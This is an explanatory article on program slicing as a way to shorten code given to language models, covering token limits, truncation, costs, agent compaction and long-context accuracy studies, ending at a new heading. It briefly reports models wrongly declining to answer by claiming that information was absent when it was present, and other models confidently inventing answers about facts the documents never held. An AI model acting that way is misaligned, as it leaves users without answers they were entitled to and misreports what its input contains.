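# Giving Language Models Only the Relevant Code: Token Limits, Distracting Context and Output Quality

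## What is a code slice, and how does a language model read one?

A code slice is the set of statements in a program that can affect, or be affected by, a chosen point in it. Mark Weiser introduced the idea in his 1979 doctoral dissertation as an aid to debugging. A programmer who sees a wrong value can search only the statements that could have affected it.

Large language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers now use them to write, review and repair code, which has brought slicing back because most programs are far larger than the part relevant to any one question. Anyone who asks a model about a program has to choose whether to show it every file in the project, a few files or a smaller extract. *CausalRepair* (2026), which presents a bug-repair system built on slices, describes slicing as a technique that has "re-emerged" for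 compressing a model's input.

### Tokens, the context window and attention

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens and turns each one into an integer from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and English averages about four characters per token, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The splits are based on statistics, so they don't always match dictionary words. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022), one of the company's tokenizers splits "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens, starting with "t", "ik" and "token". Common strings take fewer tokens than rare ones. *CASHEWS* (2026), on the detection of malicious software packages, counts two tokens for "Hello World" and six for the shorter string `_0x50e6`.

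Compilers also split source code into tokens, but a compiler's tokens follow the grammar of the programming language, and an extra space does not change them. *TokDrift* (2025) points out that a language model's tokens often don't line up with that grammar, so two programs with the same meaning can become different token sequences. Layout also uses tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025) treats indentation, line breaks and spacing as removable in Java, C# and C++, apart from a few special cases, whereas Python's syntax requires the indentation and line breaks. Removing layout therefore saves less in Python, and making the input much shorter requires removing statements.

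The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can process in one call. According to *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, this total includes the standing instructions, the earlier conversation, tool results, the model's own reasoning and the response. The window is one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 200,000 for the company's older models. If the input alone is too long, Anthropic's interface returns an error. If the input fits but the answer reaches the limit, generation stops partway. With an interface like this, truncation (cutting off text that exceeds a limit, whether or not it matters) happens either in the tool that assembles the input or in the unfinished answer.

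A model gives unequal weight to the tokens in its window. For each token it is about to produce, it computes a score against every token it can draw on, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights. *SLICET5* (He, Wang and Chen, 2025) gives the standard formula as α = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q holds vectors for the positions computing the scores, K holds vectors for the tokens being scored, and d is the length of those vectors. The weights are all positive and add up to one, so more weight on some tokens leaves less for the others. The total weight on one part of the input is its attention mass. Suppose that one relevant token scores 5 and every other token scores 0. The relevant token's weight is e⁵/(e⁵ + N), where N is the number of other tokens, which is about 60% when N is 100 and about 1.5% when N is 10,000. Real models run many such computations in parallel and in successive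 layers, and training can push the scores of irrelevant tokens very low, so this arithmetic does not prove that long inputs produce worse answers, but it gives a reason to expect it. Anthropic's documentation acknowledges that accuracy declines as the input grows, and calls the effect context rot.

### Weiser's definition

A slice starts from a slicing criterion, which consists of a statement i and a set of variables V. In *Program Slicing*, Weiser (1981) compared the criterion to a window on the program's behaviour. Each time, just before statement i runs, the window shows the current values of the variables in V. If i is in a loop, the window shows a sequence of values.

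*Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) formally defines a slice on that criterion as any executable program that meets two conditions. It must be obtained by deleting zero or more statements from the original program. On every input for which the original halts, it must also halt and produce the same values for the criterion's variables at the criterion's statement. A slice need not be small, since the whole program is always a slice of itself.

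No algorithm can always find the smallest slice. Weiser's argument uses a program that reads x and tests it. One branch runs an arbitrary function that does not involve x and then sets x to 1, while the other sets x to 2. The program then prints x. The smallest slice on that final x contains the statement `x := 1` only if the arbitrary function eventually finishes, and deciding whether an arbitrary function finishes is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves. Practical slicers are therefore conservative and keep every statement that might matter, including some that do not.

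They find those statements by following two relations. Statement B is *data dependent* on statement A if A sets a variable that B uses, and some path through the program leads from A to B without another statement overwriting that variable. *Program Slicing*, a 2008 tutorial by Gallagher and Binkley, illustrates the last condition with the lines `a = 10`, `a = 20` and `c = a + 2`. The third line depends on the second but not on the first, because the second overwrites `a`.

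*Control dependence* concerns whether a statement runs. In code with ordinary nesting, the statements inside an `if` or a loop depend on its test. *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (Tip, 1994) gives a more general definition, in which B is control dependent on A if one way out of A always leads to B and another can avoid it. The general definition is needed for code such as a loop with a `break` in the middle. A statement below the `break` is not nested inside the test that triggers it, but that test still decides whether the statement runs.

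The slicer starts at the criterion and collects the statements that set its variables, then the conditions that control whether those statements run, then the statements that set the variables in those conditions, repeating until it finds nothing new. Many tools first store these dependences in a graph, such as a code property graph, which also holds the program's syntax. The slicer then searches the graph for every node with a path to the criterion.

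### An invoice function, sliced

The Python function below adds up an invoice, builds a printable report and writes to a log.

```
 1  def invoice_total(items, tax_rate, log):
 2      total = 0
 3      report = "INVOICE\n"
 4      log.write(f"pricing {len(items)} items\n")
 5      for name, qty, price in items:
 6          total = total + qty * price
 7          report = report + f"{name}: {qty} x {price:.2f}\n"
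 8      if total > 1000:
 9          total = total * 0.95
10      total = total * (1 + tax_rate)
11      report = report + f"Total due: {total:.2f}\n"
12      log.write(report)
13      return total
```

Suppose a customer disputes the amount. The criterion is the variable `total` at line 13. Line 10 always runs before line 13 and overwrites `total`, so it is the only assignment whose value reaches line 13 directly. Line 10 reads `tax_rate`, which comes from line 1, and an earlier value of `total`. That earlier value comes from line 9 if the discount applied, from line 6 if it did not, and from line 2 if the invoice was empty. Line 9 runs only when the test on line 8 succeeds, so line 8 joins the slice by control dependence. Line 6 uses `qty` and `price` from line 5, which also controls how many times line 6 runs. Line 5 reads `items`, which comes from line 1, and the search ends there.

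```
 1  def invoice_total(items, tax_rate, log):
 2      total = 0
 5      for name, qty, price in items:
 6          total = total + qty * price
 8      if total > 1000:
 9          total = total * 0.95
10      total = total * (1 + tax_rate)
13      return total
```

Line 11 sets only `report`, which never affects the amount, but a hurried reader might have kept the line because it reads `total`. For ten pens at 2.00, one desk at 300.00 and a tax rate of 0.2, both versions return 384.

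The original has 13 lines and 431 characters, counting indentation and line breaks but not line numbers. The slice has 8 lines and 228 characters. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) reports about 3.7 to 4.5 characters per token on code for three small open models, which puts the original at roughly 96 to 117 tokens and the slice at 51 to 62. At four characters per token, the estimates are 108 and 57. Lines crowded with punctuation, such as the formatted strings on lines 4, 7 and 11, tend to need more tokens for their length. The slice drops all three, so it probably cuts tokens by a little more than the 47% it cuts in characters.

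Parts of the slice are there by convention. Line 13 sets no variable, and Tip observes that Weiser's method never includes a statement that only outputs a value. Korel and Laski (1988), in *Dynamic Program Slicing*, insisted on keeping the criterion statement because, in their experience, programmers got lost without it. The unused parameter `log` remains in line 1 because slicing deletes whole statements and does not rewrite them.

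Leaving out line 4, as the eight-line version does, is safe only if writing to the log does nothing else. That is almost certainly true, but the text of the function does not establish it. When a slicer cannot see the code behind a call, Weiser's rule is to assume that the call reads and changes everything it can reach. In Python, a `write` method could hold a reference to the same `items` list and alter it before the loop begins, so a slicer that followed the rule strictly would keep line 4.

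### Backward and forward, static and dynamic

The invoice slice is a backward slice, which contains the code that can affect the criterion. A forward slice contains the code that the criterion can affect. The forward slice from line 10 is lines 10 to 13, so a programmer about to change the tax rule can see that the logged report will change as well as the returned amount. Forward slices often can't run as programs, and this one can't because it uses `report` without creating it.

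It is also a static slice, which means it holds for every possible input. Korel and Laski proposed the dynamic slice, whose criterion adds a particular input and a particular moment in the run. For the pens and the desk, the sum before tax is 320, so line 9 never runs and the test on line 8 controls no line that ran. The dynamic slice drops both, leaving lines 1, 2, 5, 6, 10 and 13. Those six lines return the right amount for this invoice but the wrong one for an invoice of 2,000. A dynamic slice can also treat each element of an array as a separate variable, because the run fixes which element each statement touched. Simpler static methods have to treat the array as a single variable. To compute a dynamic slice, however, someone must be able to run the program on a suitable input. The Debugging Book, an online textbook, includes a Python tool that does this by recording the dependences as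 a function runs.

How much a static slice removes depends on the program. Weiser's first slicer, for Fortran, produced slices averaging 100 lines from a 380-line program and 20 lines from a 60-line program. It removed nothing from a 15-line matrix-multiplication routine, where nearly every statement affects the product. *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007) measured all the slices of 43 programs of up to 136,000 lines. With the most precise slicer, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. Slices were 50% larger when the slicer ignored which call a procedure was entered from.

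### Chunks, pruned files, skeletons and summaries

Slicing is less common than other ways of shortening code for a model. A retrieved chunk is a passage that a search tool returns because it resembles the question. Searching the invoice function for the word "total" returns eight lines, as many as the slice, but they include line 11 and leave out line 5, which gives `qty` and `price` their values. A pruned file is the original without the lines that a rule or a trained filter scored as irrelevant. A signature skeleton keeps the names and parameters of functions and drops their bodies. Here it would be line 1, which is enough to call the function but not to explain a disputed amount. A prose summary, such as "adds up the items, takes 5% off above 1,000, then adds tax", is accurate and shorter than the slice, but it can't be run.

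Any of these may serve a model well, but only the slice has a definition of relevance that someone can check against the program. *SLICEFORMER* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the check to two conditions. The slice must contain all the relevant statements and no others, and it must be an exact subsequence of the original code, with nothing reworded. Weiser's definition also allows someone to test a slice by running it and the original on the same inputs and comparing the values at the criterion. A mismatch shows that the slice is wrong, but even many matches don't prove it correct.

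The check establishes only whether code influences the criterion, and the person or tool that chose the criterion may have chosen badly. If the customer complains that the report prints the wrong heading, the slice on `total` is correct but contains none of the code at fault.

Papers on language models sometimes use "slicing" more loosely than Weiser did. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), "code slicing" includes parsing code into a syntax tree and dividing long passages into small independent segments, which are chunks by Weiser's standard. When a language model writes the slice itself, the slice may be wrong. In *Program Slicing in the Era of Large Language Models*, Shahandashti, Mohajer and colleagues (2024) asked four models to slice 100 Java programs and compared the answers with slices they had produced with conventional tools and verified by hand. The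 best model, GPT-4o, reached 60.84% accuracy on static slices and 59.69% on dynamic ones. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so those scores are out of date, but the marking method still works. He, Wang and colleagues give examples of errors by smaller models. One slice included two assignments irrelevant to the criterion, and another replaced the variable name `codepoint` with `keta`, which appears nowhere in the program.

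### What slices are supposed to achieve

There are four main claims for giving a model slices instead of files. The most direct is that slices avoid truncation, because a program too large for the context window may have a slice that fits. *CausalRepair* credits slicing with this benefit. The 2007 averages suggest that slices of very large programs may still be too long. A third of a 136,000-line program is about 45,000 lines, or roughly 375,000 tokens at the invoice function's line length, which fits in a window of one million tokens but not in one of 200,000.

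Removing irrelevant code is claimed to make a model's answers more accurate, even when all the code would fit in the input. *CausalRepair* supports this by citing "lost in the middle", the tendency of models to overlook material far from either end of a long input. *Trace Gadgets* (2025), on finding security flaws, reports that models understand code less well as inputs lengthen. Its extraction method produces code 28–34% shorter than existing methods do, and it cut the false positive rate of related methods by 29–38%. Separate experiments are needed to tell whether such an improvement comes from the input being shorter or from the code being better chosen.

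Sending a slice costs less because providers charge by the token. If the slice of the invoice function is about half as long as the full function, sending it costs about half as much. The whole bill falls by a smaller proportion, because OpenAI, for example, prices output separately and bills a model's hidden reasoning as output, and because computing the slice also takes work.

The remaining claim, that slices aid interpretation, is the oldest. Weiser expected people to find small slices "directly understandable", and he had some evidence that programmers already used slices when debugging. He gave 21 experienced programmers three programs of 75 to 150 lines to debug, then showed them fragments of the code with all the variable names changed. In almost half of the 63 cases, they said they had definitely or probably used the slice relevant to the bug, although its statements were scattered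 through the program. They recognised it about as well as unbroken passages, and much better than other scattered fragments. For language models, the hope is that people can check an answer more easily when the model worked from a slice, because there is less code to check it against.

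## What happens when the code exceeds the token limit?

A slice can prevent truncation only if the full code would otherwise be truncated. That depends on how much code the model accepts and on what the surrounding software does with any code over that limit.

### Where the text gets cut

A rejected request is the easiest failure to notice. Anthropic's interface, for example, returns an error, so the developer has to decide what to leave out. Other software makes that decision automatically. According to *CASHEWS*, detectors of malicious packages split an oversized prompt across several requests, truncate it or skip files that are too large. Splitting keeps all the code, but a variable's first assignment and its last use may end up in different requests. Skipping is a poor policy for a security tool because attackers can make their files long enough to be skipped.

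Truncation usually removes one end of the text. Suppose a tool cut the invoice function after line 9. The model would receive the sum and the discount but not the tax, so for the ten pens and the desk it would calculate 320 instead of 384. Those nine lines are valid Python, so the missing code would be hard to notice. If the tool kept only lines 8 to 13, the loop that adds up the items would be missing, but this would be easier to notice because `total` would be undefined. The eight-line slice is shorter than the nine-line fragment and gives the right amount.

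A limit inside a tool can have the same effect even when the model has plenty of room left. An agent, a system in which a model issues commands and reads the results, often reads files through a tool that restricts how much it returns. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a reading command that returns at most 8,000 characters, or about 200 lines of 40 characters. The first line of its output gives the part of the file shown, the file's total length and the command that fetches the next part. Without that header, an agent that opened a 1,000-line file would receive the first 200 lines and have no sign that the file continued.

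Because the input and the answer share one window, a long input can also cut the answer short. With a window of 4,096 tokens and 1,024 reserved for the answer, only 3,072 remain for the instructions and the code. The same constraint applies to larger windows. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a window of one million tokens and a maximum answer of 128,000, but an input of 950,000 leaves only 50,000 for the answer. Code repairs are usually short. In *SwingArena* (2025), a benchmark of real software issues, the average patch ranges from 288 tokens in Go to 1,060 in Rust. The risk is greater when the model writes whole files or reasons at length before answering.

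### How many lines fit

The number of lines of code that fit in a context window depends on how many tokens each line takes. *Correctness-Aware Repository Filtering Under Maximum Effective Context Window Constraints* (2026) found that token counts in 2,688 text files of up to 50 KB were almost exactly proportional to file size, at 0.250 tokens per byte. At that rate, a 40-character line takes about 10 tokens. 16x Prompt's *Code to Tokens Conversion*, a vendor's guide for developers, uses the same figure. Shorter lines take fewer tokens. *GREEN-CODE* (2025), a paper on the energy use of code models, reports an average of about 7 tokens per completed line in CodeXGLUE, a set of benchmarks for code models.

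| Context window (tokens) | Lines at 10 tokens each | Lines at 7 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 51 | 73 |
| 4,096 | 410 | 585 |
| 200,000 | 20,000 | 28,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 143,000 |

These are upper limits, because code always shares the window with other text, and they vary by model. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, ran ten tokenizers on the same texts and found that characters per token differed by roughly 20–50% between the extremes for most kinds of text, including Python code. Two models with the same advertised window can therefore hold noticeably different amounts of the same program. Removing layout lets a little more code fit. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, it saved 14.7% of tokens in Java files, 13.2% in C# and C++, and 4.0% in Python, so a window that held 410 lines of Java would hold about 480.

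Truncation was routine for early code models. CodeBERT, which Microsoft released in 2020, could read 512 tokens, or one or two screens of code. *CAT-LM* (2023) reports that most code-generation models by then used windows of up to 2,048 tokens. Its developers wanted a model to read a source file together with its tests, but only 35% of their file pairs fitted in 2,048 tokens, against about 82% in 8,192. They chose 8,192 tokens and went no higher because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input length. *JEMMA* (2022) reports that 81–86% of Java packages fitted in 4,096 tokens, but that even models with large windows could take in only 14–28% of medium-sized projects. Fewer than 6% of larger projects fitted any window tested.

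Claude Fable 5.2's window of one million tokens is typical of the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may take up to 922,000. AI Toolbox (2026), a third-party guide, gives 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 models, with at most 65,536 for the answer. Among models with downloadable weights, GLM 5.2 also reaches one million, but Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3 Coder Next have windows about a quarter that size. Users may get a much smaller window than the model supports. In the Gemini app, the window is 32,000 tokens without a paid plan, enough for about 3,200 lines of code.

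A million-token window can hold many whole programs. In *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild existing software, the median codebase has 8,635 lines of code, or about 86,000 tokens. Fifty Python projects sampled in *De-Hallucinator* (2024) averaged 488,635 tokens, too many for a 200,000-token window but well within a million. The largest programs are still far too big for a million-token window. The PHP interpreter, also in *ProgramBench*, has 1.97 million lines, which would fill about twenty windows of that size.

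Much of a repository is not source code. In the study of repository filtering, ten repositories held 154 million tokens in total, and an automatic filter based partly on file size cut that to 4.6 million. Such a filter can therefore remove some of the excess tokens without analysing the program.

### When the format causes the overflow

The same program can fit within the token limit or exceed it, depending on its format. In *Towards Behavior Tree-Guided Vulnerability Detection with Lightweight LLMs*, Basic and Giaretta (2026) tested three formats on Mistral Small 3.2, a model small enough to run locally. The first was plain Java source, and the second was the abstract syntax tree, which records every grammatical element of the code as a node. The third was a behaviour tree, a structure from robotics and game programming that keeps mainly the order of actions and the conditions on them. A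 five-line "Hello, world!" program becomes about 30 lines as a syntax tree and 12 as a behaviour tree. The syntax tree is so long partly because it repeats a statement's text at several levels.

The researchers tested the model on 260 of the longer programs from the Juliet suite, a collection of synthetic security tests from the US standards agency NIST. The model had a 4,096-token window, including up to 1,024 tokens of output. Every program fitted in the window both as source code and as a behaviour tree, but 174 did not fit as syntax trees.

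| Context window (tokens) | Source code too long | Behaviour trees too long | Syntax trees too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0 of 260 | 0 of 260 | 174 of 260 |
| 8,192 | 0 of 260 | 0 of 260 | 104 of 260 |
| 16,384 | 0 of 260 | 0 of 260 | 38 of 260 |

A larger window fitted most of the syntax trees but did not improve detection. The F1 score, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that were correct, stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 for source code and between 0.54 and 0.58 for behaviour trees. This was to be expected, since both formats already fitted in the smallest window. On 200 shorter programs where all three formats fitted, syntax trees gave an accuracy of 0.55–0.56, against 0.59–0.63 for plain source.

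Behaviour trees scored slightly higher than source code on the longer programs, but accuracy for both was between 0.49 and 0.52. Half the programs in the set were vulnerable, so guessing would have done about as well. The study is better evidence about which inputs fit within the token limit than about which inputs help a model find flaws.

### What long inputs cost

A program that fits in a million tokens still costs money each time a model reads it. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, but once an input passes 272,000 tokens, it doubles the input price for the whole request and raises the output price by 50%. An input of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, and one of 273,000 costs $5.46. At 10 tokens per line, the higher prices start at about 27,000 lines.

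Caching weakens the argument that slices save money. Providers can store input they have already processed and charge much less when a later request reuses it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million fresh input tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones. After the first request, rereading a million tokens of unchanged code costs as much as sending 25,000 fresh tokens. A developer who asks many questions about one stable program might therefore pay less by caching all of it than by sending a large new slice each time.

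The provider's costs rise with length too, because the model has to read the stored vectors of all the earlier tokens for each token it generates, and those vectors occupy memory. Belcak and colleagues measured the effect by serving three open-weight models at different window sizes on rented Nvidia H100 processors. They filled the servers with requests of random length up to the window and recorded the highest output rate each setup could sustain. With the price of the hardware fixed, a token generated at a 256,000-token window cost 3.6 times as much as one at 16,000 for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times as much for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times as much for Qwen 3 Coder Next. These figures exclude the cost of processing the input, which the servers had already cached.

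### Doing long tasks in short contexts

Belcak and colleagues went on to ask whether agents need long contexts at all. An agent's context grows as it works, because each command and its result join the conversation. The researchers compared three ways of handling that history:

- In *full-history accumulation*, the agent keeps everything until the task ends.
- In *end-of-conversation compaction*, the agent works normally until the conversation reaches a threshold. The model then writes a short brief, and a new conversation starts with only the original task and the brief.
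- In *single-action compaction*, the agent does this after every command.

The best briefs kept the task almost word for word, along with the agent's current plan and any facts the remaining work would need, rather than summarizing what had happened.

The main coding test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. The table shows the resolve rate, the share of issues for which the model's patch passes the hidden tests.

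| History kept | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Compaction, 48,000-token limit | 73.6% | 88.8% |
| Compaction, 32,000-token limit | 72.0% | 85.0% |
| Compaction, 24,000-token limit | 74.8% | 85.0% |
| Compaction, 16,000-token limit | 68.8% | 84.6% |
| Compaction after every action | 70.2% | 82.4% |

Frequent compaction did little harm to these two models, but the gains are less convincing. The typical full-history run peaked at only 32,000 tokens for Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT 5.6 Sol, although a few reached 200,000 and 173,000. At the 48,000-token limit, more than half of the tasks involved no compaction, so they ran the same way as the baseline. Some of GPT 5.6 Sol's 4.4-point gain (22 issues) may be ordinary variation between runs.

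Weaker models performed worse under the limit. All five open-weight models in a companion test lost accuracy when limited to 16,000 tokens. Qwen 3 Coder Next's accuracy fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between compactions. With a 48,000-token limit, its accuracy fell by only 3.8 points.

The savings depend on the prices used. Belcak and colleagues estimate that compaction made the long-running tasks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper, but they assume that providers would pass on the lower cost of serving short windows. At the published prices, compaction cut the SWE-bench bill for Opus 4.5 by 10–30% and raised it for GPT 5.6 Sol by 10–21%. Compaction can raise the bill because each new conversation replaces some cached tokens with fresh ones, which cost ten times as much, and the model also has to write the briefs.

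The researchers also tested tasks with long inputs, mostly questions about large documents. The baseline put the documents into the prompt, while the agents got them as files that they searched for keywords and read in small pieces. The agents could fall back on compaction but rarely did.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, full input | Opus 4.5, selective reading | GPT 5.6 Sol, full input | GPT 5.6 Sol, selective reading |
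|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 (mixed documents and code) | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG (reports, legal cases, papers) | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning across documents) | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Needle in a Haystack (one planted fact) | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER (planted facts, word counts) | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars (32 scattered numbers) | 65.1 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 81.2 |
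| BABILong (facts hidden in books) | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

All scores are percentages, measuring exact matches for Counting-Stars and average recall for RULER. The agents had a 16,000-token limit, except on Needle in a Haystack, where it was 48,000.

Truncation may explain part of the largest gains. RULER's inputs were 256,000 and 500,000 tokens long, so Opus 4.5, with its 200,000-token window, could not have read them whole. BABILong's inputs came in five lengths from 64,000 to one million tokens, so they would average at least 250,000 if the questions were spread evenly across the lengths. The baseline used only about 130,000 input tokens per question with either model, so either most questions were at the shorter lengths or something shortened the inputs before the models read them.

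AA-LCR is a fairer comparison because its document sets average about 100,000 tokens, and the baseline used about that many per question. Opus 4.5 gained 19 points and GPT 5.6 Sol gained one. At published prices, the cost also fell from $52.00 to $26.50 for Opus 4.5 and from $37.60 to $11.60 for GPT 5.6 Sol.

None of this tests code slicing. Compaction rewrites an agent's history in the model's own words, while a slice is an exact selection of program statements. Selective reading is more like slicing, but a keyword search finds lines that contain a word and does not follow data or control dependences.

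The agents could also go back for anything they had missed, because the repository or the documents stayed on disk. Belcak and colleagues illustrate why this matters with an agent that records a long series of coin tosses. Repeated compaction will eventually lose some of the results, and the agent will fail to answer a later question about one of them unless the full record is stored somewhere it can search. A model that receives one slice in a single request cannot retrieve a statement that the slicer wrongly left out.

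## How much does accuracy fall as an input that fits gets longer?

A model can answer less accurately from a long input than from a short one even when both fit in its context window. Some researchers measure this loss by keeping the task fixed and adding more and more irrelevant text. Others use tasks that naturally have longer inputs, such as questions about larger collections of documents. The second method is closer to real use, but its longer tasks are often harder too, so researchers can't tell from a lower score how much of the loss comes from length.

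The best-known early result is the "lost in the middle" effect, which *CausalRepair* cites in favour of slicing. According to *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), *Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported the effect after asking models questions about a set of documents. Those models are long out of date, and later evidence on the effect of position is mixed.

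### Adding irrelevant text to a fixed task

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. Chroma makes search software for AI applications, so it benefits from evidence that models do better with selected text, but it published the code for its experiments.

Most of these experiments extend a test called Needle in a Haystack, in which the tester plants one sentence (the needle) in a long text and asks the model about it. The usual version is easy because the question and the needle share words. Chroma wrote eight needles for each of two questions, varying how closely each needle resembled its question. It measured the resemblance with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It then tested inputs of eight lengths, with the needle in 11 positions, and had GPT-4.1 mark the answers.

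On short inputs, the stronger models found even the needles that least resembled the question. As the inputs grew, accuracy fell for every model, and fell faster for those needles. The question and the needle stayed the same at every length, so their difficulty can't explain the decline. Unlike in *Lost in the Middle*, the needle's position made no notable difference.

The code needed to answer a question often resembles the harder needles. A customer's complaint about a "missing discount" on the invoice from the earlier example shares no words with `total = total * 0.95`. This is only an inference, because Chroma did not test code.

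Chroma also wrote distractors and added them to the input. For the question "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", these included a tip from a college professor and the classmate's worst advice. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often gave confident wrong answers.

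In another comparison, Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. It expected a needle to stand out more in coherent essays, but all 18 models did better with the shuffled text. Chroma does not explain why. If the same is true of code, a needle could be harder to find in a complete, orderly file than among unrelated fragments.

The comparison closest to code slicing used LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. Chroma gave each model 306 questions twice, once with the full history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, which averaged about 300. Every model scored significantly higher on the short version. The Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days separated two events and replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did.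 People who knew which passages held the answer selected the short versions, so models would score lower on text selected by a slicer or a search tool.

A final test asked models to copy a list of 25 to 10,000 words in which one word repeats and a single different word appears somewhere. All the models copied less accurately as the list grew. The Gemini models typically began to insert words that were not in the list once it reached 500 to 750 words. The answer grew along with the input, so the errors may come from writing a long answer as well as from reading a long input. The result is still relevant when a model has to reproduce a whole source file to change a few lines.

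### From 8,000 tokens to a million

Newer models read much longer inputs, and some lose surprisingly little accuracy. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models on eight kinds of task. Seven of these use inputs of set lengths, most of them at eight lengths that double from 8,000 to about one million tokens. The researchers join a model's scores at these lengths into a curve and take its average height:

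average = Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

Here sᵢ is the score at length ℓᵢ, and the sum runs over each pair of neighbouring lengths. Wider gaps between lengths therefore count for more. In the average up to one million tokens, the stretch from 512,000 to one million gets half the weight, and everything below 128,000 gets 12%.

The table shows overall scores out of 100 for some of the models.

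| Model | Average up to 128,000 tokens | Average up to 1 million tokens | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.6 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.9 | 25.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% |

Across all 26 models, the mean relative loss was 24.3%. The losses on the long tasks alone were larger than these figures, because one of the three components of the overall score comes from tasks of natural length and is the same in both columns.

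Some of the loss comes from truncation, because the test software removed the middle of any input that was too long for the model. Claude Opus 4.5's score dropped from 66.4 at 128,000 tokens to 54.4 at 256,000, which is more than its window holds. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that results above 128,000 tokens reflect both weakness at reading long inputs and overflow of the window. The scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash fell gradually, by 5 to 15 points between 128,000 and one million tokens.

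The loss also depended on the task, and was largest for finding one of several similar passages and for answering questions from documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average for finding passages fell from 85.0 to 49.7 when the range extended from 128,000 to one million tokens. It still scored 98.3 over the longer range at classifying an item after reading many labelled examples. A model can often classify an item without using any particular example, but it needs the specific passage to answer a question about that passage.

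Models that reason at length before answering tended to lose less accuracy. Eleven of the 15 reasoning models lost under 25%, while losses among the non-reasoning models ranged from 19.8% to 60.5%. The two groups also differ in many other ways, so this does not show that reasoning reduces the loss.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran a larger experiment, using 172 billion tokens, on models with downloadable weights. He generated business-style documents from a database, so he knew the correct answer to every question and could mark the responses automatically. Some questions needed one document, some needed facts from several, and others were about people or details that the documents never mentioned. He ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is) and reported the best temperature at each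 length.

Of the 26 models that he tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 25 lost accuracy. The median loss was 10.4 percentage points, and the losses ranged from 3.2 points for GLM 4.7 to 28.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. The exception was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that improved from 24.8% to 28.6%, which Roig attributes to noise. He also tested 11 models at 200,000 tokens, including these five:

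| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 91.2% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 57.1% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% |

A model that loses little accuracy at one length can lose much more at the next. GLM 4.7 lost the least of all the models up to 128,000 tokens, then fell by 26 points. GLM 4.6 fell by 48 points over the same range, largely because it invented answers. It invented answers to 7% of the questions about missing facts at 32,000 tokens and to 72% at 200,000.

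Roig's longer inputs contain more documents, so part of the decline comes from harder questions, such as adding up a figure across a larger collection. Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy on questions that combine documents fell from 93.1% at 32,000 tokens to 60.7% at 200,000. Its accuracy on questions about a single document, where the task hardly changes, fell from 92.9% to 81.7%. The single-document drop is the better estimate of how much a longer input reduces accuracy, although the extra documents also add passages that resemble the right one.

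The text around the answer can affect accuracy more than input length does. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) kept inputs at about 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on a word-search task fell from 99% to 7% when they scattered near-matches through the list, though many failures came from a cap on output length.

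### Moving the question into the middle

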